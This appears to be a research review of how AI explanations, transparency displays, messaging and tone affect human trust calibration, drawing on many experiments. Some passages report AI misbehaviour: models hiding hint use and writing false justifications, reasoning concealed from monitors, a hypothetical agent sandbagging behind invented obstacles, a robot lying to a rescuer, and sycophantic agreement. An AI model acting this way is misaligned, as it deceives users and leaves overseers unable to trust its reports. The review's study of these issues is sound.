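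| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The paper concludes that showing reasoning makes people accept more answers, right or wrong. The figures don't quite support this, because people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but the same share of wrong ones. The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of both. Showing arguments for and against was the most promising approach, but each group had only 25 people and each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

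People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Reasoning persuades people when they can follow it and makes them suspicious when they can't. That suspicion was useful here because half the answers were wrong.

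People notice some flaws in reasoning much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one example each of an AI judging whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had edited some of the reasoning to leave out an important step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

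| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 16% | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

Trust did fall when the reasoning was worse, which suggests that people were reading it. But missing steps are hard to notice, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common flaw in the reasoning of six real models. Not finding a problem is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is complete. At these rates, a reader who starts out thinking there is an even chance that a step is missing, then reads the text and notices nothing, should still put that chance at about 42%. For a contradiction, it would drop to 27%.

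These rates may also be higher than in everyday use, because the researchers asked directly about errors. A confident tone made participants less likely to report an error, though it didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. The researchers also asked only whether an error existed. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes testing separately whether people can locate the faulty step, which matters to anyone who wants to correct an answer instead of just rejecting it.

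### When an AI teammate should explain itself

In teamwork, people often need an AI to explain its actions, and there may be no answer to check. In *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with scenarios in which an AI teammate explained its actions. Explanations increased trust when the AI had disobeyed an order but reduced it when the AI had lied. People's characteristics also affected how they saw these explanations.

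A possible reason is that an explanation can change what an action reveals about the AI's purpose. If a search robot refuses an order to enter a building, the rescuer may think it has broken down, until it reports that its sensors detected a gas leak. But if the robot falsely says the building is empty because it wants the rescuer to leave, explaining this later rules out an honest mistake. The rescuer then knows that the robot will deceive people when it thinks it has a good reason.

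Explaining the robot's lies lowers trust, but for calibration it is at least as valuable as explaining its disobedience, because the rescuer needs to know which of the robot's reports to believe. If a designer only wanted people to trust the robot, and so had it explain its disobedience but not its lies, the team would overtrust it.

The scenarios can't show how often an AI should explain itself during real work, because participants judged a description and didn't have to read the explanation while looking for survivors. An explanation is probably most useful when the team would otherwise misunderstand an action, as with the gas leak. If the robot explained every turn it took, the rescuer might stop listening before it said anything important.

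### Whether an explanation is faithful

The rescuer learns something about the robot only if the gas leak was really why it refused. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer or action. The argument for requiring faithfulness is that people use explanations to predict how an AI will behave in other cases. If an inspector is told that the pothole drone looks for dark patches when it actually uses something else, the inspector will distrust it at the wrong times, such as dusk.

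People often assume that an AI's explanation describes how it actually reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses gave a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers, especially when they included sources or step-by-step working. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed. A model can write a good justification for an answer that it reached in some other way, just as a person can.

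Palod and colleagues found something similar. In 57% of cases, participants said the full reasoning helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said the same of the one-sided argument in 83% of cases, although a different model had written it after the answer already existed.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by giving it a hint and checking whether the reasoning discloses using it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a test that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote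 false justifications.

However, a model can leave out a hint without giving a false account of its reasoning. As Exame also reports, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The 25% and 39% figures therefore measure how often models disclosed one particular influence, not how much of their reasoning was faithful.

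Reasoning can also be accurate but leave out most of the work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down any steps. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes. The previous best model AISI had tested could do this only for problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

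Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without instructions. But a user who sees three steps can no longer assume that the model needed only three, or that a consideration missing from the text didn't affect the answer.

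Most users don't see a model's full written reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead. Information can be lost between the model's internal processing and the text it writes, and again between that text and the summary.

Reading the full text wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, even when the reader is an AI. Developers often use one AI to monitor another, and according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these monitors typically review both the other AI's actions and its written reasoning. In one simulation that Exame describes, a monitor missed 19% of the records in which another model had broken the rules. When it could also read that model's full reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor got worse, and other experiments have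 found that reading the reasoning helps. Still, this result is what we would expect if a plausible justification can distract an AI monitor, much as it can a person.

### Useful explanations that aren't faithful

Whether an explanation faithfully describes how an AI reached its answer matters less if people can check the claims themselves. A proof is valid if every step follows, even if the mathematician first guessed the result and worked backwards. Similarly, people can check whether most South Americans live in Brazil by comparing the populations of Brazil and South America, regardless of how the AI reached its answer.

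Kim and colleagues' experiment supports this. They produced their explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, and took the sources from another AI system, Perplexity. None of this material recorded how "Theta" reached its answers, since Theta didn't exist. Yet the sources helped people reject wrong answers, and the contradictions in the explanations apparently did too. In Palod and colleagues' study, the arguments for and against the answers also came from a model that had not produced those answers.

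When someone is deciding whether to accept a particular answer, an explanation can help calibration even if it isn't faithful, as long as the person can check it and takes the trouble to do so. The high school graduates couldn't easily check a physics derivation, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source.

An explanation can also mislead when every claim in it is true, so checking the claims, however carefully, won't expose the problem. Suppose an AI recommends a job applicant and explains that she has the right licence and ten years of experience. The employer confirms both. But the AI may have ranked her first because of the university she attended, and another applicant may have the same licence and 15 years of experience. The employer would need to look at the other applications to find out.

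Even if she is the best applicant, the employer will wrongly expect the AI to favour licences and experience next time, when it will really favour the university. To decide whether to rely on it for future applicants, the employer needs either a faithful explanation or a record of how well its earlier recommendations turned out. The record doesn't depend on the AI's account of itself, but it doesn't show how well the AI judges kinds of applicant it hasn't yet assessed.

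## Status, intentions and timing in teamwork

People who work alongside an AI usually have to judge it while the work is still under way, whereas an employer reviewing an AI's ranking of job applicants can take their time. A rescuer guiding a search robot needs to know where it is, why it just turned left, and whether it will reach the far rooms before the rescue team goes in. By the time the rescuer can check the finished search, it may be too late to change it.

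### What, why and what next

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, set out what an AI teammate should make visible. They started from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of a changing environment. Endsley distinguished perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues' model has three matching levels of information about the AI:

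| Level | What the AI makes visible | Example from a supply robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "Heading for the meeting point by the north road." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it is working under | "The south road is shorter, but it's flooded and I can't cross." |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | "Arriving in about 25 minutes. It could take 35, because my map of the last stretch is old." |

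In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but an AI can leave a level out of what it displays. Someone with a few seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Chen and colleagues didn't expect more information to mean more trust, since an operator who learns that an AI is unreliable ought to trust it less. They also warned that reading what the AI displays adds to people's work.

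Good design can help operators read information faster. The report describes a proposed map that shows a vehicle with a larger icon if it can reach the target sooner, and varies the icon's opacity according to how well the vehicle's equipment suits the mission. An operator could then see at a glance why the AI didn't choose the nearest vehicle.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports an early test of the model. Participants directed a group of uncrewed vehicles, and an AI recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Everyone completed three blocks of eight missions. One block showed only basic information about the plans, another also showed the AI's reasoning, and a third showed all of this plus its projections and uncertainty. In every block, the AI was wrong on three missions because of outside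 information, such as intelligence or what the commander wanted.

Participants performed best when they had all three levels. They were also best at accepting the AI's right recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. Their trust rose, but their workload and response times did not.

The kind of mistake the AI made probably helps explain this success. If the AI shows that it chose a route to save fuel, and the operator knows that the commander cares only about speed, the operator can see where the plan fails. In the census experiment, by contrast, people had little information that the model lacked, and seeing its confidence scores did not improve their decisions.

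*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used the model, describes more mixed results. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display, people again did best with the most information, but they took longer to respond. Selkowitz and colleagues had people monitor a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants predicted the robot's future state better when they saw its projections, but also seeing its uncertainty had no further benefit.

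One extra detail in an AI's message can undo the benefit of the rest. In a study by Wright and colleagues, people guided a convoy with the help of an AI called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended changing the route. One version gave only the recommendation. A second added a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third also included when the information had come in, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

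Giving people only the reason made them less complacent about the recommendations and better at choosing routes. Those who also got the time did about as badly as people who got no reason. The review suggests the time was hard to interpret. A reader might wonder whether the fog had been there an hour ago or was expected in an hour, and even someone who read it correctly would not know whether the fog had cleared.

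People reported more trust in the two versions that left them more complacent, so a designer who had only the trust ratings would have rejected the best version. But Mercado and colleagues' participants both trusted the AI more and used it better. Their higher trust may have been justified, because an AI that shows where it is uncertain is more useful to a team than an equally accurate one that doesn't.

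The benefit of giving reasons also depended on what else people knew. In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about both routes, so they needed RoboLeader's reasons less. The reasons now seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

### Telling people, or waiting for them to ask

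An AI can have the right information and still fail to get it to the person who needs it. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) distinguish pushing information (sending it unasked) from pulling it (requesting it). A search robot pushes information when it writes "205 is next", and its human partner pulls information by asking "How many in 207".

Pulling information takes more effort. Chiou and colleagues count at least five steps: people have to work out what they need to know, form a question, send it, watch for the reply and take it in. When a teammate pushes the information, only the last two remain. Pulling also only works if people suspect there is something to ask about. But a robot that pushes information has to guess what its partner needs, and if it guesses badly, the partner has to pick the useful messages out from the useless ones.

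Chiou and colleagues compared these approaches in the Minecraft search-and-rescue testbed, with a hidden researcher controlling the robot. The 60 participants watched the robot's video feed and marked victims and structural damage on a floor plan. During each of two 20-minute missions, the robot met four blocked routes and four unexpected openings that led it to depart from the agreed plan. The researchers divided participants into four groups of 15:

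- **Always explain:** the robot gave its reason whenever it departed from the plan.
- **Explain if asked:** it gave a reason only when the participant requested one.
- **Pull prime:** it behaved in the same way, but participants had practised starting the conversation with a question.
- **Never explain:** it answered requests for a reason with "sorry, I am unable to help you with that".

The researchers added the third group because most people in a pilot study never asked the robot anything. In all four groups, the robot also sent routine updates, without being asked, about which room it would enter next and what it had found.

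The groups did not differ significantly in how many victims they recorded correctly or in how much they trusted the robot. Every group trusted the robot only moderately, although it made no mistakes and deserved much more trust. The always-explain group drew more accurate maps than the pull-prime group, but this is weak evidence because it was one of several comparisons and the overall test of map accuracy was not significant.

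The robot that refused to explain itself did no worse. One likely reason is that participants could often see the rubble or the hole in the wall on the video feed, so the explanation added little to what they knew. The routine updates may also have given them most of the information they needed for the task. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect.

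The paper concludes that a moderate amount of explanation and a robot that offers information without being asked support a team best. Since the groups hardly differed, this conclusion seems to rest on comparing how much individual teams communicated. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because a navigator who is coping well may need to ask fewer questions.

*Investigating AI Teammate Communication Strategies and Their Impact in Human-AI Teams* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) also studied what happens when an AI teammate volunteers information. According to the summary in *The AI Collaborator* (2024), proactive messages helped people trust the AI and stay aware of the situation, and people often didn't see an AI as a teammate if it sent no such messages.

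Performance followed a different pattern. In Zhang's work on proactive communication, teams whose AI volunteered no information improved more as the people and the AI gained experience together. This suggests that an AI might do well to volunteer a lot at first and less once the team has a routine. For example, a robot that always searches the left-hand rooms first could tell a new partner so, but would hardly need to repeat it after an hour.

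The information an AI volunteers also matters. In *Let's Think Together!*, teams allocated scarce resources in a simulated emergency. Messages about actions and explicitly shared goals particularly helped teams that included an AI. People may be able to infer a human colleague's goal from habit and common sense, but they have less basis for inferring an AI's. *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams* found that people's attitudes to an AI teammate depended most on features that supported their awareness of the situation or added to the team's memory. However, it measured people's perceptions of the AI and the team, and RoboLeader shows that people can think well of a version that serves them worse.

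### Training the team

An organisation can teach people how to communicate with an AI instead of redesigning the AI's messages. Chiou and colleagues' pull-prime training was a very light version of this, changing only who spoke first during practice. It led to more communication than in the always-explain group, but the extra communication did not improve performance and probably took some of the navigators' attention away from the video.

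In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Craig Johnson and colleagues (2023) compared three kinds of training for 30 crews flying simulated drones, with an experimenter posing as the AI. Some crews practised exchanging information at the right time, some learned about the AI's shortcomings, and the rest received ordinary training. The researchers then made the equipment and the AI fail during missions.

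Crews that had practised their timing photographed targets faster and overcame more of the AI's failures. Crews that had learned about the AI's shortcomings kept a steadier trust in it, but performed no better than crews with ordinary training. Knowing that a teammate sometimes fails to pass on the altitude helps only if you also know when to expect the message and what to do if it doesn't come.

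The instructions people get can also limit what they try. *Teamwork in human-machine teaming* (Funke, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) discusses work by Bibyk and colleagues on how teams develop their own ways of communicating. The examples a team sees at the start can strongly influence how it communicates, and people's beliefs about what a machine can do may restrict what they say to it. For example, someone whose tutorial showed only three-word commands might never discover that the robot could answer "Why?".

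### When a message is worth the interruption

Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude from their review that displays should help people rely on an AI appropriately without adding to their burden. These aims sometimes conflict because every message takes attention, and people in a team often have something more urgent to look at.

Whether a robot should send a rescuer a status update can depend on timing, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one update in 20 changes what the rescuer does, and that this saves two minutes. An update then saves six seconds on average, before subtracting reading time. If the rescuer is waiting for the robot and can read the update in four seconds, the robot should send it. If the rescuer is marking a victim's position, and would lose ten seconds by reading the update and finding their place again, the robot should wait for a pause. A warning that the ceiling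 is about to fall is worth sending at any moment.

The robot can only do this if it has some information about what the rescuer is doing. Otherwise, it could put routine updates on a display that the rescuer can check when convenient, and interrupt only when a message calls for action. The rescuer could then get routine information without having to write a question, and would be less likely to start skipping messages.

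Experiments may underestimate how disruptive interruptions are. In Mercado and colleagues' study, working with the AI's recommendations was the participants' main task, so reading about them was not a distraction. Wright and colleagues gave people several jobs at once, and a few extra characters of text were enough to cancel the benefit. Results from people who can focus on the AI are therefore a poor guide to how much it should write to someone who is driving, performing surgery or answering emergency calls.

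### Seeing and editing an AI's plan

Software agents built on language models, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, often show the user a plan before they begin. This lets people object while the plan is still easy to change. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people use that chance.

The 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying off a credit card or booking flights. Three of the agent's plans were good and three had flaws. Some participants could only edit the plan, some could only approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. All said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome.

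The figures for the people who could do neither give the clearest picture, since nobody had altered their plans:

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Outcome was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
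| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones, so seeing the plan evidently did almost nothing to help them tell the two apart. Neither people who could edit the plans nor those who could step in during the work were better calibrated overall.

Some of the flaws were hard for an ordinary user to recognise. The currency plan put two transactions into a single step, but the agent could turn each step into only one action, so it left one transaction out. Although the tutorial had explained this rule, a step that mentions both transactions looks complete to most readers.

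The plan for the trip, in the last row of the table, was good, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request when it carried the plan out. He and colleagues compared trust with the quality of the plan, so they counted people who trusted this plan as having calibrated trust. But the researchers had asked people about the outcome, which was nearly always wrong. In the credit card task, the plan was flawed but the agent usually succeeded. A plan is evidence of what an agent intends to do, but people also need to know whether it will manage to do it.

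Editing slightly improved the currency plan and raised that task's success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it made all three good plans worse, and people who edited plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Stepping in during the work helped most with the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Over all six tasks, people who could both edit and step in got the right outcome 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who could do neither.

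GPT-3.5 is a weak model by the standards of 2026, and a current agent could probably handle most of these tasks. That makes routine editing harder to justify, because if nearly all plans are good, most edits won't improve them and some will make them worse. Checking still makes sense for long or expensive tasks, but a list of steps may be the wrong thing to check.

Chen and colleagues' model suggests that the participants needed level 3 information, a statement of what the steps would achieve, but a list of steps is only level 1. If the agent had rehearsed the currency task without moving any money and reported "Result: one transaction", anybody who had asked for two would have noticed. The study by He and colleagues did not test such a display. It would work only if the agent produced the forecast by running the steps, since a forecast written from the plan alone could repeat the plan's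 mistake.

### Missing information and vague wording

A status message can fail because it leaves something out or because its meaning is unclear. In *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, Chen and Zhang (2025) compared these two failures in an experiment with 126 people. Each participant worked with a partner on popular science articles about astronomy. Half were paired with an AI, and the others with a trained member of the research team who they believed was another participant.

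At one point the partner left out something important, for example by replying to only part of a proposal. At another it was vague, saying, for example, "This option still needs consideration". In the paper's results, vagueness damaged people's trust, their view of the communication and the quality of the work more than omission did. The difference was somewhat larger with an AI partner. Chen and Zhang think people notice omissions sooner and can ask for what is missing, whereas a vague remark may lead them to carry on with the wrong idea.

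The evidence for this is thin. Every participant experienced both failures but rated their trust only once, at the end, so the rating can't show which failure lowered it. The effects on trust were also small. Vagueness had an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the extra effect of having an AI partner was about half that. The paper is also inconsistent about its main finding. The abstract emphasises the harm done by an AI's omissions, while the results and conclusion emphasise vagueness.

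Even if the result is right, it applies only to omissions that people can see. Someone who proposes three titles and gets comments on two knows that the third got none. But if a search robot reports "Rooms 201 to 206 searched, no victims" after its camera failed halfway through room 204, the rescuer has no reason to ask about that room and will trust the robot as much as before.

A vague report, such as "Second floor more or less done", would at least have led the rescuer to ask a question, though it might rightly have reduced their trust. Omissions that nobody notices are the most dangerous kind, but they don't reduce trust, so an experiment that compares messages by how much they reduce trust will tend to favour them.

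If the robot doesn't mention room 204, a rescuer who assumes it follows Grice's maxim of quantity will conclude that nothing went wrong there. The report literally describes where the robot went, but the rescuer reads it as describing where victims could still be.

### Reports that conceal poor work

The search robot left out the camera failure by accident or through poor design. An AI could also do less than it can without giving any sign of it. Suppose a coding agent can complete 20% of a set of difficult tasks. On one kind of project, something in its training leads it to abandon working solutions, so it completes only 10%, and in its reports it blames obstacles that don't exist.

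An invented obstacle is worse for the reader of a report than a missing detail. In Chen and colleagues' terms, it is a false level 2 message. If a model falsely reports, "I stopped because the library doesn't support this," the reader has an explanation for the poor result and no reason to look for another. A researcher who believed it might abandon a promising idea, and would misjudge what the model could do on the next task.

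One unfinished task would not reveal the problem, because the agent fails most of these tasks on any project. If the tasks were equally hard and independent of one another, a team would need about 200 of them for each kind of project to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 10% and 20% with a standard statistical test. An ordinary user who sets a task once has no other result to compare it with.

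Developers could help with some of this by requiring an agent to report what it left undone, what it tried and which checks it ran. An agent that tends to forget these things would then have to address them, and the user could see any entry it left blank. But an agent that invents obstacles could also invent entries. To guard against that, the user needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's description, such as test results from a separate program or an automatic log of the commands the agent ran. These are indexes in Peirce's sense, because the work itself produces them.

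Even a complete log would not show that the agent could have done better. To show that, someone has to give the agent comparable tasks or give the same task to another system. Most users can't run these comparisons, so they depend on developers to run them and publish the results.

If an agent's training leads it to hold back on some kinds of work, it helps the team much more by refusing openly than by presenting a poor attempt as its best. A researcher who reads "I won't help with this, because it could be used to break into other people's systems" knows that the work isn't done and why, and can dispute the reason, change the task or give it to someone else.

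## Tone, emotion and human-like language

An AI can refuse a request curtly, or it can thank the user for asking and wish them luck. Either way, the user learns that the AI won't do the work, but the tone may affect their opinion of it. Tone can raise or lower trust without indicating how accurate the AI is.

### Why people respond socially to machines

In the 1990s, the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people treat computers as social actors. In their view, people have habits for dealing with anyone who talks to them, and fall back on these habits when a machine produces the words, even if they don't believe it has feelings. In a 1997 experiment by Nass and B. J. Fogg, a computer praised people during a guessing game. Some of them knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing, but they still thought better of the computer than people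 it hadn't praised did.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) suggests that tone may matter even more with chatbots than with people. When someone advises us in person, we can also judge them by their face, their voice and what we remember of them, but with a chatbot we have little except the words. A person's manner also tends to be fairly stable, whereas a chatbot can change its tone and opinions from one reply to the next.

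"Tone" covers several cues that designers can vary separately. Suppose a search robot has found nobody in room 204:

| Cue | How the robot might report it |
|---|---|
| None | "Room 204: no victims found." |
| Politeness | "When you have a moment: no victims found in room 204." |
| Warmth | "Great teamwork so far! No victims found in room 204." |
| Assertiveness | "There is definitely nobody in room 204." |
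| Emotion and emoji | "What a relief! No victims found in room 204 🙂" |
| First-person speech | "I looked in room 204 and didn't find anyone." |
| Voice | Any of these, read aloud |

Of these cues, people most expect assertiveness to depend on the evidence, since a robot should say "definitely" only if it has checked every corner of the room. A robot that uses the word regardless of what it has checked will mislead people. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral judgements, a confident tone made people less likely to report errors in an AI's reasoning. The other cues usually don't indicate how well a robot has searched, because it can be just as friendly after a poor search.

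### Good manners and human-like agents

Research on manners in automation is older than chatbots. In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller (2004) had people do simulated flight tasks while an automated aid helped them diagnose engine faults. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time. It waited for a suitable moment to give advice in the good-etiquette condition, but interrupted people and rushed them in the poor-etiquette condition.

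Good etiquette improved both trust and diagnosis. People with the polite but less reliable aid did almost as well as those with the rude but more reliable one. This is a large benefit, but some of it may have come from less disrupted attention rather than a social response to good manners, because an aid that waits for a pause lets people finish what they are doing.

In *Almost Human* (2016), Ewart de Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and gradually made the advice less reliable. Trust fell more slowly when the adviser was more human-like, which the researchers called resilience. The effect was stronger when people had less information about how well the adviser was doing.

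Whether resilient trust helps depends on why the adviser made mistakes. An AI that is right 90% of the time has about a 61% chance of making at least two mistakes in 20 answers. Someone who gives up on it after the second mistake is overreacting, and a human-like manner might prevent that. In de Visser's experiments, however, the advice was getting worse, so people whose trust fell slowly spent longer overtrusting it.

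### Emojis and warmth

If a human-like manner can hide a decline in reliability, researchers need to vary both in the same experiment. *Human or Machine?*, a doctoral thesis (Bailey, 2025), varied an AI's use of emojis and its accuracy. Forty people, most of them students, tried to identify 30 places from pictures, with suggestions from a supposed AI and a supposed human teammate. The AI was right 90% of the time for some participants and 60% for the others, while the human was right 30% of the time. The two usually disagreed, and participants had two minutes to choose. The AI's messages contained face emojis for ten places, icons such as flags for another ten, and no emojis for the rest.

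Participants rated their trust in the AI after each place, before seeing the correct answer. Average trust was between 63 and 66, apparently out of 100, whichever emojis the AI used. The thesis reports that emojis made people rate the reliable AI's performance about four points higher. But the average ratings it lists for icons and for no emojis are nearly the same (66.1 and 66.2), so this result needs checking.

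The trust ratings were also no higher for the AI that was right 90% of the time than for the one that was right 60% of the time. This weakens the finding about emojis, because ratings that didn't reflect such a large difference in reliability could easily miss a small effect of tone. One possible reason the ratings didn't rise with accuracy is that participants had to choose between the AI and a human teammate, and even the less accurate AI was right twice as often as the human.

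*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested a stronger form of warmth on 407 people in Britain. Participants read that experts wanted a city to set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, and decided whether to approve the budget. Then they talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The warm version greeted them, praised their questions and used emojis. Some participants also got explanations that referred to their jobs or hobbies.

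Warmth had no detectable effect on trust or on people's decisions. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The version that was only warm lowered people's confidence in the experts by about seven points less, out of 100, than the plain version did. The version that was both warm and personal was about as persuasive as the plain one.

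Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, since earlier research found that emoticons have this effect in formal settings. They also point out that people already found the plain assistant fairly warm, rating it 4.5 out of 7. Language models are friendly by default, so a few emojis may not add much. The experiment can't show whether warmth led anyone to a worse decision, because the flood barrier was fictional and there was no right answer.

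### First-person speech and voice

First-person speech can make a message more useful. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, hedges made people significantly less likely to agree with an AI that performed poorly, but only when the hedges were in the first person. People may react more strongly when a speaker admits doubt than when the doubt is stated impersonally.

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 people answers from a simulated language model, either as text alone or as text with speech. The system called itself either "I" or "the system". People thought the information was more accurate when they could hear it as well as read it. Using "I" also raised perceived accuracy, but only in one of the contexts tested.

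A voice gives the listener more to interpret than text does. A human colleague who hesitates before reading out a number may be unsure of it, so the hesitation can be what Peirce called an index, a sign caused by what it indicates. If a speech program reads every number in the same calm voice, the listener can't learn anything about a number from the calmness, but someone used to human colleagues may still find it reassuring.

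### When warmth comes with more errors

These experiments mostly kept the AI's answers the same and changed only how it expressed them. Training a model to be friendlier may change its answers too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing their content. They used the rewritten responses to train five models, including GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version.

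The warm models gave wrong answers to questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to about 11 when the user stated a false belief. For example, if a user writes that they feel down and think the Earth is flat, a warm model might offer sympathy and agree.

To check whether retraining alone had damaged the models, the researchers trained three of them on cold, direct versions of the same responses. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one did worse on general knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem. Asking an ordinary model to be warm, without retraining it, produced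 smaller and less consistent effects.

So warmth can be a diagnostic cue, because the friendlier of two versions of the same model may be less accurate. Suppose the original is right 80% of the time and the warm version 73%. A user who expects both to be right 80% of the time overtrusts the warm version by seven points, and one who expects 85% from it because it is friendly overtrusts it by 12. The experiment measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show how many users would overtrust the warm version. It also used models that are now old, and Ibrahim and colleagues think developers might avoid the loss of accuracy by training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

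### Flattery and agreement

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users too much. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Flattery and agreement can affect trust differently, because flattery changes the AI's tone while agreement changes what it tells the user.

Agreement is normally good evidence that an answer is right. In the earlier example, a doctor was right 90% of the time and an independent AI 80% of the time, so an answer they agreed on had a 97% chance of being right. If the AI is sycophantic and adopts the doctor's answer in 70% of the cases where it would have disagreed, that chance falls to 92%. Of the 100 mistakes the doctor makes in 1,000 questions, the independent AI would object to 80 and the sycophantic AI to 24.

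A doctor who doesn't know that an AI tends to agree with its users will take its agreement as independent support. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found this kind of effect in an experiment, where people became more confident without getting any closer to the truth when the information they received depended on their own hypothesis.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that replies from eleven language models approved of users' actions 49% more often than replies from other people did. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the user's intention to clean up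 and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's reply, which either approved or disapproved of their behaviour and was written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI.

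People trusted the approving AI more, rating its ability 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher. They were also more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, people whose AI had approved of them rated themselves 25% more in the right than those whose AI had not, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The warm style had no significant overall effect on trust or on how people judged themselves.

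There was one sign that tone mattered. Approval raised people's belief in the AI's integrity less when the reply was also warm. Sun and Wang found something similar when 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either kept giving both sides or adopted the user's view, and it either praised the user or stayed neutral. People rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7:

| | Kept giving both sides | Adopted the user's view |
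|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Stayed neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

A chatbot that agreed with participants apparently seemed sincere when its tone was neutral, but seemed to be trying to please them when it also praised them. Sun and Wang conclude that trust followed the same pattern, although they infer this from a statistical model in which authenticity affects trust. Participants also perceived very little difference in tone, rating the chatbot that praised them 4.97 for how complimentary it was and the neutral one 4.81.

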